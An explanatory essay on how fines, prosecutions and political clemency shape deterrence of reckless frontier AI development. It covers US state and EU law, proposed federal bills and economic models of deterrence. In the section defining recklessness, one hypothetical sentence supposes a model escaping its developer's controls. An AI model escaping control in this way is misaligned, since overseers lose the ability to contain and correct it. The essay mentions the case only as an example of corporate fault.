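# Penalties for reckless AI development and the problem of political clemency

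## The penalties AI developers face and the ways a government can forgive them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. Since 2024 the European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws requiring these companies to assess severe risks from their models and report serious incidents. A company that breaks these laws can be fined. Members of Congress have proposed larger fines and, for one kind of violation, prison.

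Government officials have to carry out each of these threats, often years after the violation and sometimes after an election has changed who is in charge. They can decline to bring a case, settle it for very little or, where the violation was a crime, forgive it. A developer that expects leniency has less reason to delay a profitable release for the sake of safety. So the question is which penalties a developer would still take seriously if it expected a lenient government to take office, and how easily that government could undo each of them.

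### What counts as reckless

In law, a person acts recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. This wording comes from the Model Penal Code, a template statute published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Many states have copied parts of it. Under the code, the disregard must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. Negligence is a lesser fault, in which a person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Someone who acts with intent wants the harm to happen.

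Suppose a developer's engineers find and document that a new model gives real help with making a dangerous virus. The company's safety framework (its published account of how it will assess and control severe risks) rules out releasing such a model without certain safeguards. Executives read the engineers' memo and release the model anyway because a competitor is about to launch. This is a fair example of recklessness. If nobody had thought to test for this ability, the fault would be negligence at most. Hiding an incident is usually deliberate, and it also tends to prove that the company was aware of the risk. For example, a company that conceals a model's escape from its controls and keeps running the model can hardly claim that it saw no danger.

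A detailed safety framework makes recklessness easier to prove because it records in advance which capabilities the company considers dangerous. Prosecutors have less evidence to use when the framework is thin. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an analysis of state and federal frontier AI law, Elon Musk's company xAI meets California's requirement to publish one with a "barebones" framework.

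The harder argument in an AI case would probably be over the word "unjustifiable". A developer could admit that it knew of a danger but argue that the model's benefits justified it. The U.S. House of Representatives' pending *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes the same weighing in its safety standard, under which a developer's precautions are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

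No US statute in force appears to make reckless AI development itself a crime. Under general criminal law, prosecutors could charge manslaughter if someone died, fraud if the company lied to investors, or making false statements if it lied to federal officials. New York and a number of other states also punish reckless endangerment, which requires a serious risk to other people but no actual harm. Prosecutors use it for conduct such as gunfire and dangerous driving, and applying it to the release of an AI model would be new.

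Export law comes closer to applying to a frontier developer than any of these. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which, as Bullock explains, in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. Wilfully violating export controls is a federal crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. But the crime would have been defying the order, regardless of how carefully the company had built the model.

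### Fines already in law

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and that, with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), a company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

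The penalty clause in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* applies only to large frontier developers. It covers failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with one's own framework. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. It is a civil penalty, meaning money owed to a government for a violation that is not a crime. The attorney general does not have to prove recklessness, so a developer that merely forgets to report an incident can still be fined, although deliberately hiding one would presumably count as more severe. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but do not face this fine.

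For the smallest company that the clause covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Earlier versions of the bill were harsher. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, lists the changes legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and narrowed the incidents a company must report. A company must now report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only if the theft results in death or injury, so it would face no fine for keeping quiet about a theft that has not yet hurt anyone. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set fines for the gravest violations at up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train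 the model, and up to 30% for a repeat. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat.

New York scaled back its RAISE Act in much the same way. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with maximum civil penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the version that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated lowered these to $1 million and $3 million. The state attorney general enforces the act. The Paypers, a trade news site, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

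Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Bullock reads its transparency rules as substantially identical to California's, but the law adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Bullock doubts that they will be effective, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor and the state has little capacity to police the arrangement.

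The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Under Article 101, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The Act covers any provider that puts such a model on the European market, even if its headquarters are elsewhere. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider broke the rules "intentionally or negligently". The providers' duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission's power to fine them began on August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

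### What Congress and the companies have proposed

As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted no penalties of its own for frontier developers. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which proposed penalties of at least $1 million a day for developers of the most advanced models. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would cover developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, and it would set civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*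 (2026). The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) also lists injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. The draft's transparency and auditing duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Bullock found a gap in the draft's enforcement. The government could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records. But if the auditor judged the developer's precautions inadequate, the developer might not have to do anything meaningful about it.

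The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on July 23 with Trahan among the cosponsors, is a stand-alone bill Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traced to the broader draft. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. It sorts companies by size. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years; for a "very large" one the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The text in the U.S. House of Representatives sets out these penalties:

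- Up to $1 million per violation for breaking the rules on safety frameworks, audits or incident reports, with each day counting as a new violation. The US attorney general can sue, and so can state attorneys general who have opted in to receive the reports.
- $10,000 a day for a large developer that operates a frontier model without registering.
- Up to $10 million per violation per day for breaching an emergency order, by which the Secretary of Commerce can suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Only the US attorney general can sue for this one.
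- For a person who wilfully violates such an order, or directs someone else to, a criminal fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both.

Because the FRONTIER Act counts violations by the day, a company that hid a reportable incident for 100 days could owe up to $100 million. SB 53 has no daily multiplier, so on a plain reading the same failure to report would be one violation, with a penalty of at most $1 million. Defying a provisional emergency order for its full 45 days could cost a company $450 million.

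Even the criminal clause punishes only wilful disobedience of an order the Secretary has already issued, not recklessness itself. In criminal law, "wilful" generally means knowing that one is breaking the law. An executive who knowingly released a dangerous model before any order existed would commit no crime under the bill. The bill also only partly closes the gap that Bullock noticed. A very large developer must tell its auditor what it intends to do about each recommendation, and it can owe a penalty for failing to answer or for misleading the government, but the bill does not list rejecting the advice as a violation.

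A federal lawsuit would also take precedence over a state's. If the US attorney general sues over the same violations, the state's case stops, and it resumes only if the federal one ends without a binding resolution on the merits. A federal settlement for a small sum might therefore permanently end the state's case if a court entered it as a final judgment. The bill would also displace the state laws it resembles, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists all three.

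Its prospects are uncertain. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls for civil penalties tied to a company's global annual revenue that rise with repeated violations, and for legal authority to block dangerous releases. This is closer to the European model than to anything in US law. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic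 to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on October 20. In November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined a law based on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing the frontier as a whole. These headings describe duties and limits, and none mentions a penalty.

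### How a penalty can fail

If the developer that released its model in breach of its own framework also hid an incident afterwards, there are several ways it might pay little or nothing.

Even when the government wins, an AI developer might pay a fine smaller than what it gained by breaking the rule. Sometimes the legislature set a low maximum, and sometimes officials settle for a fraction of what the law allows.

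If the conduct was a crime, prosecutors might choose an agreement over a trial. In a deferred prosecution agreement, they file charges but suspend them, then drop them if the company meets agreed terms, typically a payment and a promise to reform. In a non-prosecution agreement, they promise not to file charges as long as the company meets the terms.

Officials can also close an investigation, withdraw a lawsuit or give up an order they have already won. A new administration can do this in cases its predecessor opened.

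Finally, a president or governor might grant clemency, which formally forgives an offence or reduces its punishment. A pardon forgives the offence and ends any punishment not yet carried out. A commutation reduces the sentence but leaves the conviction in place.

Presidents and, in many states, governors can grant clemency. Prosecutors and agencies show enforcement leniency when they drop, suspend or weaken a case, or settle it for a small sum, without any pardon. The distinction matters more than usual for AI because pardons are mainly for crimes, and the fines developers now face in California, New York and the EU are civil. A California governor who wanted to spare a developer would have no conviction to pardon. The state's attorney general, whom voters elect separately, could spare the developer by never filing suit, and under SB 53 nobody else could collect the fine.

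The FRONTIER Act would create a federal crime, which a president could pardon. But a lenient administration would seldom need a pardon. The Secretary of Commerce could decline to issue the emergency order on which the crime depends, or the Justice Department could decline to prosecute. Voters can hold a president to account for a pardon, which has a name and a date on it, but a decision not to open a case may leave no public trace.

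## Deterrence, and why fines on large companies often fall short

A company that skips a safety test saves money at once and may never pay for it. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker set out how a rational offender would weigh the gain against the risk. In *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of that essay, a person breaks the law if doing so offers more expected utility than using the same time and resources in some other way. Suppose an offence brings in Y, the probability of conviction is p, and the punishment is equivalent to losing a sum f. The offender's expected utility is then

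EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U is the value the offender places on a given sum of money. The first term covers conviction and the second covers getting away with it. For an offender who is indifferent to risk, U is simply the money itself, and the expression reduces to Y − pf. The offence pays whenever Y is greater than pf.

The expected penalty, pf, is the size of a penalty multiplied by the chance that the government will impose it and carry it out. A fine deters a company that calculates this way only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain, so the fine must be larger than the gain divided by the chance of having to pay.

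A hypothetical developer with $30 billion in annual revenue can gain $500 million by skipping a legally required test, because its model then reaches customers before a rival's does. If there is a 40% chance that the government catches the company and makes it pay, the fine must exceed $500 million ÷ 0.4, or $1.25 billion, to deter the violation. That is about 4.2% of the developer's annual revenue.

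If the law caps the fine at $1 million, as California's does, the expected penalty is $400,000 and the developer comes out $499.6 million ahead. Better policing can't fix this, because even a developer sure to be fined would lose only a five-hundredth of the gain. A fine of 3% of turnover, the rate in the EU's AI Act, would be $900 million. The expected penalty would then be $360 million, so the developer would still gain $140 million on average by skipping the test. Better policing would help in this case, because the fine starts to deter once the chance of paying it rises above about 56%.

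The 40% is the product of several probabilities. Nagin's *Deterrence* describes the certainty of punishment as a series of conditional probabilities, such as the chance that the authorities catch the offender and the chance that they convict an offender they have caught. If the government has an 80% chance of discovering the skipped test and a 50% chance of then collecting the fine, the overall chance is 40%. A developer that expects a future government to be forgiving would put the chance of collection lower.

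The chance of being fined may be even lower than 40%. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, cite an estimate that only a third of frauds by large public companies ever come to light. At one in three, the developer's fine would have to exceed $1.5 billion, even if the government penalised every violation it found. Delay also raises the fine needed. If the developer gains its $500 million now, has a 40% chance of paying the fine in five years, and can earn 10% a year in the meantime, the fine has to be about $2 billion.

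Becker concluded from the formula that, if only the product matters, a government can save on police and courts by catching fewer offenders and punishing each of them more harshly. But if the chance of paying fell to 1%, the fine on the invented developer would have to exceed $50 billion, more than it earns in a year and a half. A fine that large weakens the case for using this approach on AI, though it might otherwise suit a field where few officials can judge whether a test was adequate.

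### When the harm is larger than the company

A developer might not have $50 billion. Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this weakens liability, the legal duty to compensate victims. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a possible $100,000 judgment as if it were $30,000, since a court can take no more than that. Shavell also imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant even if it is not worth the risks, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

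The mathematics is short. A company chooses a level of care, x, measured by what it costs. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident would cause losses of L, the best outcome for society is the level of care that minimises

x + p(x)L

which is the cost of care plus the expected losses. But a company with assets y, smaller than L, can lose only y. If it is indifferent to risk, it minimises x + p(x)y instead. It therefore stops spending on care too soon, and if its assets are small enough it takes no care at all.

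This problem is acute when the harm is catastrophic. Suppose that the invented developer could pay at most $60 billion before it went bankrupt, and that its model could help someone start a pandemic costing $1 trillion. A $200 million safeguard would reduce the chance of this from 0.5% to 0.4%. That prevents $1 billion of expected losses, so the safeguard is worth buying. But it reduces the developer's expected bill by only $60 million, so the developer does better without it. If the pandemic would cost $10 trillion instead, the safeguard would prevent $10 billion of expected losses but still save the developer only $60 million.

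This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it took too little care. Under that rule, the developer would face an expected bill of $300 million (0.5% of $60 billion) without the safeguard and nothing with it, so spending $200 million on the safeguard would make sense. But a court has to know what proper care would have been, and for frontier AI there is little settled practice to compare a company against.

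Insurance could fill the gap, but judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines laws that require companies to hold assets or insurance before they may operate. Requiring developers to post money in advance is based on the same idea.

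Fines for breaking safety rules avoid much of this problem. The government can fine a developer for skipping a test whether or not a disaster follows, and a company with $30 billion in revenue could probably raise $1.25 billion. But ability to pay still matters. Admati and colleagues point out that companies already in debt have strong incentives to borrow more, which can limit how much a government can later collect from them. Officials may also hold back because a crippling fine would hurt employees and customers, or because politicians protect a company they consider important.

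### What researchers have found about deterrence

Under Becker's formula, a 40% chance of a $1 billion fine deters a company as much as an 80% chance of a $500 million fine. But Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, concludes from reviews of research on ordinary crime that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

Nagin relies particularly on five studies of imprisonment. In Richmond, Virginia, prosecutors moved gun cases into federal courts, where sentences were much longer, and researchers found no apparent effect on homicide. Two studies of young people reaching the age at which adult courts handle their cases found no convincing drop in offending, even though the young men in one study thought their risk of jail for car theft had risen by about five percentage points. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had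 two serious convictions with a sentence of 25 years or more for another felony, and their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a similar group with one such conviction. Nagin considers this a small effect for such long sentences. The largest effect came from a randomised trial in which people who had not paid court-ordered fines faced a short but nearly certain jail term, and many of them paid.

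All of this evidence concerns individuals, and mostly prison, so we can infer little from it directly about a company that has lawyers and can calculate the cost of a fine. One of Nagin's points does seem to apply to companies. Lengthening an already long sentence deters few additional people, while a small increase from a low starting point can make a real difference. The fines that US states can impose on AI developers start very low, so raising a maximum from $1 million to $1 billion would be quite different from raising a prison term from 20 years to 25.

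Evidence on companies is more limited. In *What Works?* (2016), Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues pooled 80 effect sizes from 58 studies of laws, punishments, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these. Of the single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and its effect varied with the type of study. Combinations had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals.

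*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier and longer review by the same team, shows more clearly how small these effects are. Ten correlations between punishing companies and their later or current compliance averaged 0.083, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.18, so the true effect could be zero. Six correlations for combined measures averaged 0.114, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.22. Only the second average is statistically significant, but the two intervals overlap almost completely, so it would be rash to conclude that combinations work and punishment alone does not. The less rigorous studies also tended to find stronger deterrence. 3ie, an organisation that appraises research on public policy, has high confidence in this review and low confidence in the later one by Schell-Busey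 and colleagues.

These reviews do not show that a large enough fine would fail to deter companies. Simpson and colleagues note that companies usually face a low risk of being caught and that fines are often smaller than the harm. If most of the fines in the underlying studies were too small to outweigh the gain, Becker's model would also predict a weak effect.

Counts of repeat offending fit that reading. *Sanctioning corporate crime*, a study of the 50 US companies with the highest revenue, found that every one was a repeat offender and that they averaged about 12 violations a year between 2016 and 2020. Some repetition is to be expected, because very large companies have many more opportunities to break a rule than small ones. But *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, a study in the *Texas Law Review*, also found that repeat offenders paid smaller fines than other companies as a share of their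 assets and revenue. The average US fine for a financial violation between 2020 and 2024 was a little over $27 million, according to one software vendor's count reported in *Financial Violations Make Up Only 7% of Corporate Offenses* (Post, 2025). The invented developer would need a fine about 46 times as large.

Price-fixing is a more encouraging case. PYMNTS's *Recidivism, Multiple Offending, and Serial Offending in Antitrust* (2026) reports that repeat offending under the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, was once common but appears to have stopped since 1999, after penalties rose sharply. They rose for both companies and individuals, and some executives went to prison, so it's hard to tell how much the fines contributed.

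### Can a fine make things worse?

A small fine can also backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child collected at least ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

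At the six centres, late arrivals rose from an average of 8 a week per centre to about 16 while the fine was in force. They stayed near that level after the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week. The other four centres had no comparable rise.

Many people take this to mean that parents stopped feeling guilty about keeping a teacher waiting because they felt that the fine paid for it. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that the fine changed what parents believed would happen if they were late. The parents' contract did not specify this, so they may have worried that a centre would eventually exclude their child. Once the centre announced a fine, they concluded that nothing worse was likely. This would explain why the lateness continued after the centres dropped the fine.

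The result has not been found everywhere. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) studied a fine for late pick-ups in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris with 32 municipal centres. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, after the town introduced the fine. Officials had consulted parents beforehand and explained the burden on staff. The fine also rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The study had no control group, so other changes may have contributed. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, presented the Israeli situation to online survey participants as a hypothetical. In the initial results, fines reduced how late people expected to be.

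The guilt a parent feels towards a tired teacher has no close equivalent in an AI developer's boardroom, although employees who care about safety may lose an argument more easily once a colleague can put a price on the violation. The information effect seems more likely to carry over. A developer that faces a vague duty and an unpredictable regulator may imagine severe consequences. If a statute sets a maximum of $1 million for each violation, the developer knows the worst case, at least for the violation itself. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would have kept parents punctual, and the French scheme kept exclusion in reserve. For a developer, the equivalent of exclusion would be losing the right to release a model.

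### Large fines in practice

Governments have fined large companies far more than $1 million. The table compares some of the best-known penalties in finance and technology with each company's revenue the year before.

| Company and conduct | Year | Penalty | Share of previous year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase, sale of faulty mortgage securities | 2013 | $13 billion | about 13% |
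| Bank of America, sale of faulty mortgage securities | 2014 | $16.65 billion | about 19% |
| Google, favouring its own shopping service | 2017 | €2.42 billion | about 3% |
| Facebook, breach of a privacy order | 2019 | $5 billion | about 9% |
| Apple, restrictions on app developers | 2025 | €500 million | about 0.1% |
| Meta, its "pay or consent" choice for users | 2025 | €200 million | about 0.1% |
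| Google, favouring its own advertising technology | 2025 | €2.95 billion | about 1% |

In 2012 Facebook accepted an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that forbade it to mislead users about their privacy but carried no fine. In July 2019, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million users, the FTC accused Facebook of breaking the order and settled for $5 billion, far more than any earlier privacy penalty.

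Facebook's fine was 9% of its revenue, more than twice the share that the invented developer would need to pay. But a fine deters by exceeding the gain, and the gain from years of looser data sharing is hard to measure. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, and one of them, Rohit Chopra, argued that Facebook might have gained more than $5 billion from its violations. The company had told investors in April to expect a penalty of between $3 billion and $5 billion, and its share price probably reflected that already, so the slight rise in the price on the day newspapers reported the deal is only limited evidence that the fine was too small.

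The settlement also imposed a new 20-year order that required a privacy committee on the company's board, an outside assessor, and regular certifications by the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had failed to comply fully with this order too, and proposed to bar it from profiting from data on users under 18. Meta disputed the allegations. The FTC relied partly on gaps that the assessor had identified, which suggests that requiring an assessor made violations easier to find, even if the fine had not prevented them.

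The mortgage settlements were larger still, although $4 billion of JPMorgan's and $7 billion of Bank of America's took the form of relief to borrowers and communities. The banks had packaged and sold the worst of the loans before the 2008 crash, so the penalties came six years or more after the profits. In 2020 JPMorgan paid another $920 million because traders had placed orders they intended to cancel, to move the prices of precious metals and US government bonds. The practice had begun by 2008 and continued into 2016, more than two years after the bank's $13 billion mortgage settlement. Those traders had nothing to do with mortgages, and JPMorgan employed more than 200,000 people, but a fine that changes the conduct of only one department has deterred the company only to a limited extent.

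Google's 2017 fine is the closest parallel to a fine under the EU's AI Act, since it came to about 3% of revenue. The European Commission found that Google had demoted rival shopping services in its search results while displaying its own prominently. Google then let rivals bid for places in the same display, but it fought the fine in court until it lost its final appeal in September 2024. In March 2025 the Commission issued a preliminary finding under the newer Digital Markets Act that Google Search still favoured Google's own services over competitors'.

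The EU's Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's first two fines under it, on Apple and Meta in April 2025, were far below that maximum. Apple's fine of €500 million was about half a day's revenue. Apple nevertheless changed its terms for app developers in the EU that June, shortly before it would have faced further penalties for each day of non-compliance. A daily penalty can put more pressure on a company than a one-off fine, but only if it is larger than what the company gains from each further day of violation.

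These cases suggest that a fine in the billions may not be enough to deter a large company. They cannot show what the companies would have done without a fine, and several of the later accusations were unproven. The two European fines of €2 billion to €3 billion on Google were each less than two weeks of its revenue at the time.

### Who pays, and what else it costs them

Critics also argue that corporate fines punish the wrong people. Shareholders pay, including pension savers who knew nothing about the violation, while the executives who approved it may have left with their bonuses. Much of Bank of America's mortgage liability, for example, came from Countrywide and Merrill Lynch, which it took over during the financial crisis, so many of the shareholders who paid had owned neither company when the loans were made.

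One argument for corporate fines is that they are supposed to work through shareholders, who profit from violations. If violations start losing money, shareholders have a reason to appoint directors who insist on obeying the law. This is plausible where outside shareholders have control, but at Facebook, Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes, so outside investors could not have removed him however much the fine cost them.

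The answer also depends on the size of the fine. Admati and colleagues modelled a company whose board sets its manager's pay, while the manager divides effort between a beneficial activity and a harmful one. The board wants the highest profit after fines. If the harmful activity is still profitable after expected penalties, the board can use shares to reward the manager for pursuing it. If the government then raises the fine, but not by enough to make the activity unprofitable, the manager would cut back under the old pay contract. But the board can write a new contract that restores the incentive, and in some versions of the model this cancels the whole effect of the increase.

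This result is theoretical and assumes that penalties are too low to make misconduct unprofitable, so it does not count against fining the invented developer more than $1.25 billion. But it does give reason to doubt that a $900 million fine would achieve most of the deterrence of that larger fine.

Defenders of fines reply that the fine is only part of what a company loses. Customers leave, victims sue, and regulators impose new duties, all of which add to Becker's f. With a $900 million fine, the hypothetical developer would need to expect only another $350 million of such losses if caught. Its total loss would then be $1.25 billion, and a 40% chance of losing that much offsets the $500 million gain.

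Damage to its reputation can easily cost a company more than a fine, but this depends on whom the company has harmed, because people are quicker to stop buying from a company that cheats them than from one that harms others. The economists John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied penalties announced by British financial regulators. When a firm had wronged its own customers or investors, its market value fell by nearly nine times the amount it had to pay. When it had wronged third parties, they found no reputational loss. Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly reached a similar conclusion about US companies that had broken environmental laws, whose losses in market value were about the size of the legal penalties.

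Damage to reputation probably does less to deter catastrophic AI risks, because most victims of a pandemic or a cyberattack would not be the developer's customers. A business that uses a model to write software loses nothing when the developer skips a test for help with biological weapons, and may even be glad to get the model sooner. A leak of customers' data, by contrast, would harm the customers themselves. Reputation therefore probably adds most to the penalty for failures that customers would punish anyway.

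Private lawsuits have a similar limit. In 2022, Meta agreed to pay users $725 million over Cambridge Analytica, equal to about 15% of the FTC's fine. Those users could point to data that the company had shared, but if an AI developer skips a test and no harm results, usually nobody has an injury to sue over. If the harm is catastrophic, the developer may be unable to pay the damages.

Duties to monitor and report look more useful, because they raise the chance of being caught next time, but it matters how a government obtains them. US prosecutors often offer companies lower penalties for reporting their own violations and setting up compliance programmes. *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Admati and colleagues' summary of their work, reports that in 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan promised no prosecution and no financial penalty for companies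 that report certain financial crimes and cooperate, even if the press has already exposed the misconduct. Admati and colleagues accept that such offers expose some hidden violations, but argue that the discount also makes committing them more profitable.

Suppose a voluntary programme raised the invented developer's chance of a penalty from 40% to 60% but halved the $900 million fine in return. The expected penalty would fall from $360 million to $270 million, making it more attractive to skip the test. Admati and colleagues prefer mandatory monitoring, audited reports and rewards for whistleblowers, which can increase detection without reducing the fine. If those measures raised the chance to 60% with the full fine in place, the expected penalty would be $540 million, and the developer would do better to run the test.

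## Credibility, and why a later government may not carry out the threat

In the running example, we assumed that any government would try equally hard to collect the fine when we put the chance of paying at 40%. A developer has reason to doubt this, because years can pass between a skipped test and a final judgment, and the government may change in that time. A penalty is credible if those who might break the rule believe the government will carry it out, whoever holds office.

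Credibility is developers' belief that the government will still want to enforce the law. It is separate from how severe the penalty is and how likely a violator is to be caught and lose the case. A country could have enormous fines and excellent inspectors, and its AI developers might still expect the next president to let them off. Hiring more inspectors would not change that expectation. Even a government that fully intends to collect a fine will deter nobody if developers assume it is bluffing.

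Becker's formula can include this. Let q be the chance that the government forgives a developer it could otherwise have made to pay. The expected penalty falls from pf to

p(1 − q)f

so the fine deters only if it is larger than Y ÷ [p(1 − q)]. For the invented developer, a 50% chance of forgiveness doubles the required fine from $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion, or about 8% of its annual revenue. At a 90% chance of forgiveness the fine would have to exceed $12.5 billion.

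Forgiveness also limits what better policing can do. If a $900 million fine had a 50% chance of being forgiven, a developer that was sure to lose its case would expect to pay only $450 million, which is still less than it gained.

A lenient government might settle for a fraction of the fine instead of forgiving all of it. If it settled for a fifth, the required fine would be about $2.1 billion instead of $2.5 billion.

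Raising the maximum fine may not increase deterrence, because a larger fine may be harder to enforce. More employees, lenders and customers will ask the government to waive it. Suppose the chance that the government waives the fine is 50% for a fine of $1.25 billion and 75% for one of $2.5 billion. Once a fine is imposed, the expected payment is $625 million in both cases.

### Why a government would abandon its own threat

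Economists call it time inconsistency when a government has good reason to make a threat but later has good reason not to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) introduced the idea, and one of its examples is a flood plain. The government wants nobody to build houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But once houses are standing, dams and levees are worth their cost, so the government builds them. People foresee this and build the houses anyway. The government ends up with the outcome it wanted to prevent, even though its goals never changed and each decision made sense at the time.

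The best-known application is to central banks. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a central bank free to make a new decision each time can produce higher inflation in the long run. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* finds the same problem in bank regulation and taxation, and notes that limiting policymakers' discretion can improve the result.

A fine for skipping a safety test has the same structure. The threat is useful before the developer decides whether to run the test. Afterwards, the fine's only benefits are the money and the warning to other companies, which officials have to weigh against a long lawsuit and possible damage to a large employer. The public would probably insist on punishment if the skipped test led to a disaster, but if nothing happened, few people would notice that the government had dropped the case. The threat is therefore weakest for violations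 that happen to do no harm, which safety rules have to discourage in order to prevent disasters.

In the flood plain example, the same government makes the threat and abandons it. An election makes the threat even less credible, because the new government may never have wanted it. Electing people who care about AI safety would not fully solve the problem, since they too could find reasons to make an exception.

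In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling studied how to make such threats believable. He argued that a threat commits someone to an action they would rather not take when the time comes, so it persuades only if they have given up the freedom to back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and its enemy knows this. A negotiator can also send an agent who has no authority to compromise. Schelling also suggested dividing a large threat into a series of small ones, so that the first is easy to carry out and shows that the rest are serious. Daily penalties, like those in the FRONTIER Act, could work this way. A government that would hesitate to demand $1.25 billion might still collect $1 million for the first day of a violation.

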